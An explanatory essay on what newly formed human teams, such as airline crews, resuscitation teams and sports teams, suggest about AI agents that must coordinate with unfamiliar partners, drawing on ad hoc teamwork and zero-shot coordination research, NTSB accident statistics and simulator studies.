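# What newly formed human teams teach about AI agents joining unfamiliar groups

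## What is an ad hoc team, and how is the problem stated for people and for machines?

An ad hoc team is one whose members must work together immediately, without having trained or planned together. Airlines, hospitals and fire services depend on such teams every day. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have worked on how to build a robot or a software agent (a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) that cooperates well with partners it has never met.

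Airline pilots are a familiar human example. Captain Chesley Sullenberger and First Officer Jeffrey Skiles first met on January 12, 2009, according to the journalist William Langewiesche's *Fly by Wire*. Three days later, their Airbus struck a flock of geese after taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. The plane landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. All 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, partly credited the pilots' "crew resource management", their trained way of dividing the work and keeping each other informed.

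At a House hearing the following month, in the record published by U.S. Congress (2009), Skiles put the pair's combined flying time at 40,000 hours. Nearly all of those hours were with other people. The two men knew the job thoroughly and had known each other for three days. Team familiarity is the amount of experience that members have of working with one another, and it is a different quantity from experience of the task: a person can have a great deal of one and almost none of the other. (Three days is also generous. A crew on its first flight together has had the time it takes to walk to the gate and run the checklists.)

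### Teams that start at full speed

Flight crews are what Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012), in *Setting the tone*, call swift-starting teams: ad hoc teams of trained specialists in stable roles who begin an interdependent task immediately. In their description, the members are competent, know their complex working environment, and work fast under obvious time pressure. The roles stay the same while the people who fill them change, and nobody can do their part properly without the others.

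The stable roles matter because nobody chooses the team. A rostering system assigns two pilots to a flight, and whichever nurses and doctors are on shift respond to an emergency. In a crisis, the Port of Rotterdam assembles a team that includes a fire captain, a police captain and a medical adviser, but who fills each role depends on the time of day.

Older research on groups described a slower process. In the best-known model, which the psychologist Bruce Tuckman published in 1965, members get to know each other (forming), quarrel over who does what (storming) and settle on rules (norming) before they become productive (performing). Zijlstra and colleagues point out that most swift-starting teams finish their job and disband before they could reach the productive stage of such a model. Airlines, for example, rely on crews that work well without going through the earlier stages. Such teams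 must have something in place of those stages, most obviously what their members bring with them.

A role does not fully determine how someone behaves, though. Of two first officers with the same license, one may offer suggestions at predictable moments while the other alternates between long speeches and silence. Because of such differences, Zijlstra and colleagues observed 18 newly formed crews, and they found that the more effective ones had steadier patterns of talk.

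The Hudson crew also shows two ways that people who barely know each other coordinate. The FAA recounts that after the landing, Skiles started the evacuation checklist while Sullenberger opened the cockpit door and ordered everyone out, but the flight attendants had already begun the evacuation. Sullenberger's order was explicit coordination, which works by speaking or signaling. The attendants used implicit coordination, anticipating what the situation required and acting without waiting for a request. Implicit coordination rests on a shared mental model, the overlapping knowledge of the task, the roles and the teammates that lets members expect the same things. A willingness to rely on strangers also helps. Swift trust is trust that people give before any shared experience, based on someone's role, training or institution, as when a first officer hands the controls to a captain they met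 an hour ago.

### The machine version

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) turned the problem into a formal challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They start with several bystanders who run to help after a bicycle accident in a foreign park. The bystanders need to call an ambulance, check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor, but no one knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak the same language. They are an ad hoc team but not a swift-starting one, because they have no roster, assigned roles or guarantee of competence. Pick-up soccer is a gentler case, in which a good player who joins strangers quickly works out whether to take the center or a supporting position.

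The research problem now called ad hoc teamwork is to build an agent that cooperates well with teammates that had no part in its design or training. Stone and colleagues had in mind rescue robots that different countries send to the same earthquake, and newer programs that must work with old ones nobody can change any more.

They also specified how to evaluate success by comparing two candidate agents, *a*₀ and *a*₁, using a domain *D* of tasks and a pool *A* of possible teammates. In robot soccer, for example, each opposing team is a separate task. The comparison runs as follows.

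1. Draw a task at random from *D*.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents from *A* whose expected score on that task reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put *a*₀ in the empty place, run the task, and add the team's score to *a*₀'s total. Do the same for *a*₁, with the same teammates and the same task.
5. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player.

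The minimum in step 2 excludes teams that were failing before the newcomer arrived. Because both candidates fill the same gaps, a persistent difference between their totals comes from the candidates themselves. The candidates may know the domain and the general limits of the pool, such as a maximum teammate speed of two meters per second, but not which teammates they have drawn this time. The result holds only for that domain and pool, so an agent that beats its rival among cautious teammates could lose to it among reckless ones.

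The procedure grades one individual by a team's results. Zijlstra and colleagues instead compared whole crews, as much of the human research does. Such comparisons can show that familiar crews do better than new ones, but not which member would have fitted into any crew.

Researchers have since refined the scoring. The current method, which *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for such experiments, adopts as best practice, averages an agent's results over a set of teammates that its developers kept out of its training. Since a poor result may only mean a weak teammate, researchers first divide each result by what the best possible partner would earn with the same teammate. Eight points count as 0.8 if that partner would earn ten, and as 0.4 if it would earn twenty. In large games no one can compute the best possible partner exactly, so the divisor is an estimate. Some agents in the *JaxAHT*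 experiments beat the estimate, and the library's developers had to raise it.

In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agent cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand, which rules out joint training and roles fixed in advance. It can influence how they behave only through actions they observe. All teammates share an objective, although some may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of studies are narrower, giving every agent the same reward, and that teammates have mostly differed only in style. Older experiments also tended to allow either no communication or a small fixed set of signals, whereas *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) lets language-model agents talk freely.

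The first of those assumptions makes the machine problem harder than the one the pilots faced. Sullenberger and Skiles had fixed roles and had learned the same procedures, though not together.

### Three things a newcomer has to work out

Melo and Sardinha (2015), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates' task*, divide the newcomer's work into identifying the task, identifying the teammates, and planning. Their example is a company in which two programs assemble computer packages. One specializes in monitors and buys the display panel, and the other specializes in desktop computers and buys the motherboard. Shipping is cheapest if both parts come from the same supplier. When one program fails, the company replaces it with a general-purpose program.

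The replacement must first discover which of the two programs it has replaced, and so which part to buy (task identification). It must then learn how the surviving program behaves, especially which supplier it tends to choose (teammate identification). Finally, it uses what it has learned to choose its own purchases (planning). In practice these steps overlap, because the main evidence about the task is what the teammate does, and interpreting that evidence requires some idea of how the teammate makes decisions.

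For years researchers simplified the problem by assuming that agents already knew part of what they needed to know. According to *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023), the earliest agents knew both the task and their teammates' behavior in advance and only had to plan. Later agents had to infer the behavior, and Melo and Sardinha made the task unknown as well. Airlines simplify the problem in a similar way, for practical reasons. A pilot learns the task from the roster and can predict most of what the other pilot will do from that pilot's role and training, so much of what looks like quick coordination between strangers is work that an institution did for them years earlier.

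### Two conventions

Even skilled agents can fail to coordinate. For example, two robots approaching each other in a corridor pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left, but collide if one swerves to its right and the other to its left. A safe pass scores 1 and a collision scores 0. "Swerve right" and "swerve left" are each a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of coordinating that works only if all members use the same one.

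Now let many developers each train a pair of robots, separately. Every pair soon settles on a side, and from then on it scores 1 every time. Nothing favors either side, so half the pairs settle on right and half on left. Take one robot from each of two different pairs and let them meet. Both keep right with probability ½ × ½, both keep left with probability ½ × ½, and so the average score is

¼ + ¼ = ½.

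*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives nearly the same case: robots that learn separately to swerve left or right crash half the time when they meet. They crash because they have not agreed on which way to swerve, not because they lack skill. More practice with their own partners cannot fix this, because they already score perfectly with those partners.

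If 90 percent of developers end up with right-swerving robots, perhaps because they all live in countries that drive on the right, the average rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. More options lower the average. With ten equally good conventions and nothing favoring any one of them, strangers match one time in ten.

An agent's score with copies of itself or its training partners is its self-play score, and its score with independently built partners is its cross-play score. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual calculation, which uses a square table with the trained pairs listed along both edges and a score for every combination. Self-play is the average along the diagonal, where each pair meets itself, and cross-play is the average of all the other cells. The corridor robots have an expected gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 between the two, and a gap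 that size means the agents rely on habits that outsiders do not share. The partners usually aren't built independently, because most researchers run a single program several times from different random starting points. To check whether this inflates the results, Wolski and colleagues also varied details of the code. For one training method in one game, this made almost no difference (4.89 points against 4.85).

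Now suppose the two robots meet ten times, and one of them never changes its habit. The other can watch the first encounter and copy the side its partner chose. It loses the first point half the time and no points after that, for an average of 0.95. But if both robots copy, a pair that starts on opposite sides will swap sides and collide every time, and the average over all pairs is back to 0.5. Treutlein and colleagues describe a method that the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed in 1999 to avoid this problem, in which both agents choose at random until their choices match, then keep those choices. In the corridor, this leads to about one collision on average. So whether adapting helps depends on whether and how the partner adapts.

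### Coordinating at the first attempt

In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately must coordinate at their first meeting, with no chance to revise what they learned. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give the example of several firms that build self-driving cars and cannot consult each other about the cars' strategies. The problem is to find a learning rule that all the firms could adopt so that their cars can coordinate.

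Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine because those give the most points, but two such agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Hu and colleagues propose a method called other-play, which trains an agent with a partner for whom the nine interchangeable levers are shuffled at random. The shuffling prevents the pair from settling on one of the nine, so the agent learns to pull the tenth, and two agents trained this way score 0.9 on their first attempt.

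Treutlein and colleagues use the levers to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination. An ad hoc teamwork agent has to do its best with whatever teammates exist. If those are ordinary self-play agents, it should guess among the nine levers, for an expected score of 0.11, because none of these teammates will pull the tenth. A zero-shot agent assumes that its partner also prepared for strangers, so it pulls the tenth. Each agent would do badly with the other's partners. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, which is reasonable, but the assumption about the partner changes which lever the agent should pull.

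Treutlein and colleagues proved that when several shuffle-proof solutions tie for best, separate agents using other-play can still pick different ones. Other-play also needs an option that stands apart from the rest, like the tenth lever. The corridor as described offers only left and right, so other-play scores at most 0.5 there. If a robot could also slow down, losing some time, that might serve as its 0.9 option.

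Pilots fall somewhere between the two problems. Like the zero-shot agents, they have all prepared to work with strangers, but they have also agreed on much more than a learning rule, including which words to use and who says them.

### From people to machines

People who have never met often coordinate well. To justify copying a mechanism from human teams to AI agents, the mechanism must pass three checks, together called the transfer test: it must help people, its preconditions must be able to hold for AI agents, and it must have already helped AI agents work with unfamiliar partners.

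Success in people alone settles only the first of these, because human mechanisms depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Swift trust in a captain depends on an airline and a licensing authority that vouch for the captain, and an agent from an unknown developer may have no comparable backing. Fixed roles require somebody with the authority to assign them to every member. People also share many associations unrelated to the task. In a classic puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling, people asked where to meet a friend they have lost in New York City can pick a place that stands out to both. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such clues from zero-shot coordination. Language models learn from human writing and may well have absorbed many of them, but this needs to be measured.

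The third check is separate from the second because a mechanism can be feasible for machines and still not help. It also has to rest on cross-play, since a change that improves self-play may do nothing for play with strangers, as the corridor shows. Developers know how to build an explicit model of an agent's teammate, for example, but the benefit varied by game in the *JaxAHT* experiments. The best agent of this kind clearly beat an ordinary learning agent at Overcooked, a cooking game in which one player may fetch onions while the other delivers dishes. Explicit modeling brought little or no benefit in a food-gathering game, and in a reduced version of the card game Hanabi the agents that used it scored markedly lower than the one that did not. The developers' explanation is that Overcooked forces partners into complementary roles, so the right move depends heavily on who the partner is,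 whereas in the other two games an ordinary agent may already pick up what it needs to know.

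## What does it cost an aircrew or emergency team to work with strangers?

Airlines mix their crews because of scheduling flexibility and pilots' preferences, which have little to do with safety. The psychologist J. Richard Hackman, who with colleagues gathered data on more than 300 crews at ten airlines, explains the system in Harvard Magazine's *Cockpit Teamwork*. Airlines schedule each pilot individually and can move them between aircraft and partners, sometimes within a single day. Hackman estimates that scheduling pilots in fixed groups would cost an airline millions of dollars in lost flexibility. Pilots like the arrangement too, because union contracts let senior pilots choose the trips they prefer, such as two flights a month to Hawaii instead of two a day to Dayton.

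Hackman thought everyone agreed that crews who stay together would perform better. Some accident records and a NASA simulator study support that view, but a US Air Force study suggests the opposite. The size of any benefit depends heavily on which crews researchers compare.

### New pairs in the accident record

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board concluded that the crew's actions had caused the accident or contributed to it. Large US airlines had 293 accidents in those years, and the 37 were among the 75 that the board investigated as major accidents.

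The board knew whether the captain and first officer were new to each other in fewer than half of the 37 accidents. Of the 15 accidents for which it knew how many days the pair had flown together, 11 (73 percent) happened on their first day. Of the 16 for which it knew how many flights they had made together, 7 (44 percent) happened on their first flight.

These percentages mean little unless we know what share of ordinary flights have a new pair. If an airline formed new pairs for every flight, all of its accidents would happen on a pair's first flight, however safe such flights were.

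To estimate how common first flights together were, the NTSB asked four airlines how long their pairs stayed together, on average, during one month of 1993. A pair that flies *n* flights together has one first flight, so the share of first flights is 1/*n*. The share of first days together can be calculated the same way. At one large airline, first flights made up 2.8 percent of the total, or one flight in 36.

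| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with information | 44% (7 of 16) | 73% (11 of 15) |
| Ordinary flights, large airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary flights, large airline 2 | 3.9% | no data |
| Ordinary flights, small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary flights, small cargo airline | 7.1% | no data |

The 1/*n* rule is exact only if new pairings begin at random times. An airline that changes all its pairings on the first of the month violates that assumption, but the NTSB considered the assumption reasonable for the industry as a whole.

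New pairs are much more common in accidents than on ordinary flights. If they make 10.5 percent of all flights, the highest of the four estimates, and have 44 percent of the accidents, their accident rate is proportional to 44/10.5, or about 4.2. The rate for other pairs is proportional to 56/89.5, or about 0.63. A first flight is then between six and seven times as likely as a later one to end in an accident of this kind. With the lowest estimate, 2.8 percent, the ratio is 27. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since even with the highest estimate, the probability of seven or more first flights among 16 accidents is less than one in a thousand.

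The missing information is a bigger worry, because investigators may have been more likely to record how long two pilots had flown together when that time was short. In the worst case, if every pair without a record was familiar, first flights would make up 7 of 37 accidents, or 19 percent, which is still nearly twice the highest base rate. First days would make up 11 of 37, or 30 percent. That is more than four times the estimate for the large airline, but no higher than the estimate for the small passenger airline, whose pairs lasted little more than three days.

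New pairs may also differ from established ones in other ways. More than half of the first officers in the 37 accidents were in their first year in that position. A new first officer is a stranger to nearly every captain, so inexperience may explain part of the apparent danger of flying with a new partner. The NTSB could not determine how unusual these first officers were, because experience varied so much among the four airlines it used for comparison. Delays may be another difference. Of the 31 accident flights with records, 17 had left late or were running behind schedule, and a delay can both rush a crew and force a last-minute change of pilot.

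The board did check whether the apparent risk of unfamiliarity came instead from having the captain at the controls, and found no sign that it did. The question arose because many captains choose to fly the first flight with a new first officer themselves, and captains were flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Among the 15 accidents for which the board had the information, the crew was on its first flight together in 5 of the 12 with the captain flying and 2 of the 3 with the first officer flying.

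### How a new partner might contribute

In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member failed to notice or challenge someone else's mistake, a problem that unfamiliarity could plausibly make worse. Most often, the captain failed to act, for example by not abandoning an unstable approach to the runway, and the first officer did not speak up.

In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration about the same accidents, the board explains why such silence is understandable. When a captain fails to act, there may be no clear moment to object, and the first officer may wait, hoping the captain will act soon. Objecting to a decision can also look like challenging the captain's authority. A first officer who has spent two weeks with a captain probably has some idea how late that captain tends to make decisions, and so can tell more easily than a stranger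 could whether the captain is just late or has forgotten.

Fixed roles do not always prevent confusion. In December 1990, a DC-9 at Detroit taxied in poor visibility onto an active runway, where a Boeing 727 hit it during takeoff. The NTSB cited "a virtual reversal of roles by the DC-9 pilots" in its findings on the cause.

### Later accidents are harder to interpret

Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, examined 50 major accidents from 1991 to 2010, among them the Hudson landing. Twenty-five of the 46 accidents with information (54 percent) happened on the first day of the crew's current trip. For 11 of 24 crews (46 percent), it was the first trip the two pilots had ever made together, as it was for Sullenberger and Skiles. (The paper's conclusion puts first-ever trips at 54 percent, but that is the share of crews who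 *had* flown together before.)

Boss and colleagues conclude that less familiar crews had higher accident rates, but their data cannot establish this because they have no figures for ordinary flights. By the 1/*n* rule, a crew that stays together for two days spends half its time on its first day, and Harvard Magazine puts the typical life of a crew at one or two days. If that was true of the airlines in the sample, 54 percent is roughly what we would expect even if familiarity made no difference.

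Captains and first officers may also often be flying together for the first time. One large airline that the NTSB surveyed had 1,073 first officers flying on a single day in 1993, so a captain there could easily go a long time without flying with the same one twice.

Boss and colleagues, unlike the NTSB, included accidents that investigators did not blame on the pilots. These accidents partly substitute for the missing base rate, because mechanical failures and bird strikes should affect new and established pairs about equally often. If unfamiliarity leads to mistakes, new pairs should be more common in the accidents that investigators did blame on pilots. Boss and colleagues found no significant difference, either for first days or for first-ever trips.

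This is weak evidence against a large effect. Investigators faulted the pilots in 34 of the 50 accidents, which leaves at most 16 for comparison, too few to reveal anything but a very big difference. A good crew can also stop a mechanical fault from becoming an accident, so familiarity could matter in both groups.

The older accidents therefore suggest that working with strangers substantially raises an aircrew's risk of an accident, while the newer ones don't show how large the effect is. The effect may have shrunk between the two periods. In 1994 many airlines still offered training in crew resource management voluntarily, and the NTSB had been pressing the FAA to make it compulsory. But without knowing how often ordinary crews were new to each other after 1990, we cannot distinguish a real improvement from a difference in scheduling.

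### Tired crews who flew better than rested ones

Simulators avoid the base-rate problem because researchers can choose which crews to compare and give them all the same flight. In 1986 Foushee, Lauber and colleagues at NASA published *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, a study of fatigue among pilots on short routes. Twenty volunteer crews flew a full simulated trip in a twin-engine jet, first doing routine work and then handling an unexpected mechanical fault that kept them very busy. Half of the crews came to the simulator within two or three hours of finishing a demanding three-day run of short flights. The others had just had at least three days off.

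The crews who came straight from duty were more tired, as expected, but they flew better. An expert observer rated them significantly higher on several points that matter for safety, and they talked to each other more.

The pilots who had just finished three days of duty flew better despite being tired, probably because they had spent those days working together. The NASA researchers compared crews who had recently flown together with crews who had not. According to the NTSB's summary, the familiar crews performed significantly better and, in particular, made fewer serious errors.

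The NTSB thought its own accident figures supported this result, and they are consistent with it. But individual practice could also explain the result, because pilots who have just finished three days of short flights have recently practiced many more takeoffs, landings and checklists than pilots returning from three days off, regardless of who they flew with. To separate the effects of shared and individual practice, the study would have needed pilots who had all flown equally recently, some with their simulator partner and some with other people.

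### Air Force crews who stayed together

Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, got a different result with crews of the KC-135, a US Air Force plane that refuels others in flight. Nine crews were fixed, meaning the Air Force had put them together indefinitely. The other eight were formed crews, which work together briefly and then disband, as airline crews do. All 17 flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency, while trained observers recorded their errors and teamwork.

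The fixed crews made 4.4 minor errors per mission, and the formed crews made 2.6. The two groups did not differ in major errors or teamwork quality. Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline once crew members become too familiar with each other.

Complacency is a reasonable explanation for why the fixed crews made more minor errors but not more major ones. Two people who have flown together for a year may stop reading out items that each knows the other has checked. An observer would probably count every omission as a minor error, whether or not it put anyone at risk. Newly formed crews have no shared habits to rely on, so they may follow the written procedure more closely.

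Chance is also a reasonable explanation. If fixed and formed crews were really equal, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 28 (*p* = 0.036). That would be fairly persuasive if Barker and colleagues had made only one comparison, but they looked at minor errors, major errors and teamwork. With three independent comparisons, the probability that at least one crosses the usual 5 percent threshold by luck is

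1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

The size of the difference is also very uncertain. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 3.5 extra minor errors per mission, so the true gap could be anywhere from trivial to larger than the formed crews' average.

This result is too weak to show that familiarity does harm, but it gives some reason to doubt Hackman's confidence in permanent crews. The tanker crews who had stayed together showed no advantage on any measure, although with only 17 crews the study could have missed a moderate one.

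The Air Force and NASA results can both be right because they concern different amounts of time together. NASA compared pilots who had recently flown together with pilots who had not. Barker and colleagues compared crews who had been together indefinitely with crews who had been together for a short time. If most of the benefit comes in the first few days, that would explain both results. Sports teams, whose members may play together for years, provide much better data on long-term effects.

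### Three doctors and a cardiac arrest

Medical research covers much shorter periods. Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2009), in *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, ran a randomized trial with 100 teams of three doctors at a simulation center in Basel, Switzerland. Half the teams were general practitioners and half were hospital physicians. They analyzed 99 teams because one video recording was incomplete.

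The patient was a mannequin with a pulse and moving eyelids, and an operator spoke through a loudspeaker in its head. It represented a 66-year-old man who had felt dizzy after an exercise test. Two minutes after the doctors came in, his heart went into an abnormal rhythm and he lost his pulse. A nurse working for the researchers helped only when instructed.

In the "preformed" teams, all three doctors heard the man's history and were in the room from the start. In the ad hoc teams, only one doctor, chosen at random, heard the history and started in the room, while the other two waited next door. If the first doctor did not call them within 15 seconds of the cardiac arrest, the researchers sent them in, so every team was complete within 20 seconds. The patient stayed in cardiac arrest for three minutes whatever the doctors did.

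The main outcome was hands-on time, the number of seconds in those three minutes when somebody was compressing the chest or giving an electric shock. The observers also classified everything the doctors said.

| Average per team | Ad hoc (50 teams) | Preformed (49 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on time in the first 180 seconds | 93 s | 124 s |
| First appropriate action | 43 s | 24 s |
| First defibrillation (electric shock) | 107 s | 67 s |
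| First dose of epinephrine | 210 s | 157 s |
| Chest compressions per minute | 85 | 82 |
| All remarks | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Leadership remarks | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Directions to a colleague | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Tasks assigned to a named or chosen person | 0.7 | 1.7 |

(The paper's abstract has the two defibrillation times the wrong way round. Its results table and discussion both make the ad hoc teams slower, by 40 seconds.)

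Before the trial, Hunziker and colleagues chose 18 seconds of hands-on time as the smallest gap that would matter to patients, and the actual gap was 31 seconds. Eighteen of the 50 ad hoc teams took more than two minutes to give the first shock, compared with 6 of the 49 preformed teams. Based on earlier research, Hunziker and colleagues estimate that a 40-second delay in defibrillation raises mortality by about 5 percent.

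The doctors in the ad hoc teams were no worse at the physical task, compressing the chest at about the same speed as the others once they had started. Hospital physicians compressed faster than general practitioners (90 times a minute against 77) and gave the first shock sooner, but their hands-on times were almost identical, at 110 and 108 seconds. So the time teams spent treating the patient depended on how the team had come together, and hardly at all on which kind of doctor was in it.

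The ad hoc teams made about as many remarks as the other teams, but fewer were directions to teammates and more were attempts to take stock, such as asking what the team should do next. Across all the teams, each additional direction was associated with 4.6 more seconds of hands-on time. At that rate, the three directions that a typical ad hoc team lacked would account for about 14 of the missing 31 seconds.

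That calculation assumes that giving directions causes doctors to spend more time on the patient. The causation could also run the other way, because a leader has more to correct when a team is already working. Directions also explained only 16 percent of the variation in hands-on time. Hunziker and colleagues still recommend that resuscitation training cover how to organize a team, and trials of briefings and leadership training can test whether that helps.

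### What the trial measures besides unfamiliarity

Members of the "preformed" teams had spent only a few minutes together on the case before the arrest. In pilot runs, about five minutes of hearing the history and examining the patient together was enough for a team to organize itself, and longer periods feasible in a simulation brought no significant advantage. Hunziker and colleagues do not report whether any of the doctors already knew each other, but random assignment should have made existing acquaintance equally common, on average, in both kinds of team.

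The teams differed in what had happened just before the arrest. In each ad hoc team, two of the three doctors arrived late and had not heard the patient's history. Lateness alone cannot explain the results. Even if the ad hoc teams lost all of the first 20 seconds because of it, that would leave unexplained 11 of the 31 lost seconds of hands-on time and 20 seconds of the 40-second delay in defibrillation.

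The missing history is harder to adjust for. The latecomers knew nothing about the unconscious man, so either the first doctor had to stop and explain or they had to work without knowing. Some of the extra stocktaking in the ad hoc teams may just have been people trying to find out what was going on.

This makes the trial a realistic measure of how much performance suffers when a team is assembled in the middle of an emergency, since the people who respond in a real hospital usually lack that history too. It is a much less precise measure of the effect of working with a stranger. Hunziker and colleagues suspect that teams with more time together would have beaten the ad hoc teams by more. They may be right, but they did not test any such teams, and the tanker crews are a reason for caution.

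The doctors were largely unaware of the problem. Afterward, ad hoc teams rated their own performance about as highly as preformed teams did, and the ratings were unrelated to how well the teams had done. At the start of the debriefing, hardly anyone remembered delays or interruptions that were obvious on the video. Asking the members of a new team how it went is therefore a poor way to find out how much their unfamiliarity hurt their performance.

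## What do sport and competitive gaming show about changing teammates?

Studies of crews and emergency teams usually have only a few dozen teams to compare, whereas sport has thousands of matches. Professional leagues publish every lineup, score and player's record, and transfers, injuries and suspensions constantly change who plays. Researchers can therefore see how the same team does with different players and follow teammates for years.

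These records can also mislead. Coaches tend to keep a winning group together, so a long partnership may be a result of success as well as a cause. Scores also depend on the opponent, who may be stronger on the day a newcomer plays. Professional teammates are rarely strangers in the way two pilots can be, because a new signing has normally trained with the club before playing for it. Sport is therefore better evidence about the effects of more or less familiarity between teammates than about the first minutes of a new team.

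### Counting wins together

In *Prior shared success predicts victory in team competitions*, Mukherjee, Huang and Neidhardt (2018) distinguished how often teammates had played together from how often they had won together. They expected wins to matter more because they argued that proud people remember more and share more of what they know, while people who are losing withdraw. Their data came from four professional leagues and Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base.

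A team's figure for a match is the number of earlier matches that two of its players had won together, averaged over every pair of players it used. Five players form ten pairs, so if the pairs' shared wins add up to 50, the team's figure is 5. In the leagues, the count covers up to ten years and stops before the season under study, while in Dota 2 it covers a single week.

Their model predicts the margin between two teams:

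margin = team baselines + effect of skill differences + θ × (difference in shared wins).

Here θ is the change in margin that goes with one extra shared win per pair. Skill means averages such as goals and assists per game. The baselines absorb whatever stays constant about a club during the season, such as its budget. (Dota 2 teams form for one match only, so that model has no baselines.)

| | Matches | Variation in margin explained, without and with shared wins | Winners predicted correctly, without and with shared wins |
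|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 1,315 | 24.4%, 25.6% | 69%, 71% |
| Soccer (English Premier League) | 380 | 28.4%, 31.0% | 73%, 76% |
| Cricket (Indian Premier League) | 74 | 26.9%, 42.5% | 71%, 78% |
| Baseball (Major League Baseball) | 2,422 | 6.4%, 10.5% | 59%, 65% |
| Dota 2 | 4,357 | 0.9%, 2.3% | 54%, 56% |

Shared wins went with better results in all five, but the effect was mostly small. In basketball, ten extra shared wins per pair were worth about 1.3 points, enough to turn an even match into one that the team wins 55 percent of the time. The improvement in cricket looks dramatic, but it comes from 74 matches and a model that also had to estimate two baselines for each of nine teams. (Mukherjee, Huang and Neidhardt (2019), in *Author Correction*, later amended the article, but only its funding acknowledgements.)

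The study does not clearly separate success from time spent playing together. It treats a pair that has won 30 of its 40 matches together the same as one that has won 30 of 100. The main models do not include the total number of matches teammates have played together, so they cannot show whether winning together matters more than playing together.

### Do shared wins make a team better?

Shared wins might improve a team, or they might just identify players who were already good together. Suppose half of all pairs suit each other and win 60 percent of their matches, the other half win 40 percent, and no pair ever improves. If a pair has just won its first match, the probability that it is a well-suited pair is 0.6, so its chance of winning the next one is

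0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A pair that has just lost has a 48 percent chance of winning its next match. Past success predicts victory in this example even though the players have learned nothing from playing together. The real effect in Dota 2 is about as small. With one extra shared win per pair, a team that would otherwise have an even chance wins 53 percent of the time.

The problem is greater when players choose their own partners. Alhazmi, Horawalavithana and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on Team Formation in Online Games*, followed 384,066 players of Battlefield 4, a shooting game where people pick their own squads. The more matches two players had in common, the more likely they were to be in the same squad, and squad members were much closer in rank than would be expected by chance. The researchers presume this is partly because successful pairs stay together and unsuccessful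 ones split up, but they did not check the results of earlier matches.

In the leagues, coaches choose the lineup. The counts of shared wins include only wins from before the season, so a team's figure changes during the season only when its lineup does. The figure is high when the long-serving players are fit, and those may simply be the best players. The skill averages should correct for this, but in soccer they cover only goals, shots and assists, which are poor measures of a goalkeeper's or defender's skill.

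The score of a match can also affect the lineup. A baseball team that falls behind often brings on extra pitchers. If they are new to the club, they lower the team's average of shared wins, so losing has caused the low average. Mukherjee and colleagues separately tested the four infielders, whose positions require close coordination, and found no significant effect of their shared wins in 2013 and only a weak one in 2012. This is hard to explain if shared wins help because players learn to coordinate.

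A coach choosing between two lineups can use players' past wins together as a guide, regardless of why they predict later wins. But those wins are weak evidence that strangers would start winning if they spent time together.

### Several seasons together

Mistakes between teammates measure coordination more directly than wins do. In *The impact of team familiarity and team leader experience on team coordination errors*, Sieweke and Zhao (2015) counted bad passes in the NBA over nine seasons. They measured familiarity by the number of seasons each pair of players had spent together, weighted by the players' time on court. They also adjusted for the team's record in the previous season, because clubs may keep successful teams together.

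More familiar teams threw fewer bad passes, up to a point. The average team threw 6.4 per 100 plays. Teams one standard deviation above average familiarity threw about 0.3 fewer per 100 plays than teams one standard deviation below it, or one fewer every three games. If familiarity followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of teams would fall between those two levels.

Among teams more than about 1.9 standard deviations above the average in familiarity, greater familiarity was associated with more bad passes. Sieweke and Zhao attribute this to habit, since players who know each other very well may stop paying attention to what is different about the current situation. Habit could also explain why the Air Force tanker crews made more minor errors after staying together. But few basketball teams are familiar enough for bad passes to start increasing, and the level at which this happens is uncertain.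 It fell to 0.6 standard deviations above the average when Sieweke and Zhao left out the 13 most familiar of their 267 team-seasons.

The results for coaches were less expected. Teams threw fewer bad passes the longer their coach had been with them, but they threw more if the coach had a lot of experience with other NBA teams. Sieweke and Zhao suggest that these coaches bring methods that clash with what the players already do.

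### Substitutes and players sent off

The closest parallel in sport to one newcomer joining a group already at work is a soccer team replacing an injured player during a match. *How Team Familiarity Mitigates Negative Consequences of Team Composition Disruptions* (Pasarakonda, Maynard and colleagues, 2023) uses Premier League matches from between 2006 and 2009 to compare these substitutions with dismissals, after which a team has to continue with ten players. The abstract gives the sample as 2,280 games, but there were 1,140, each counted once for each team.

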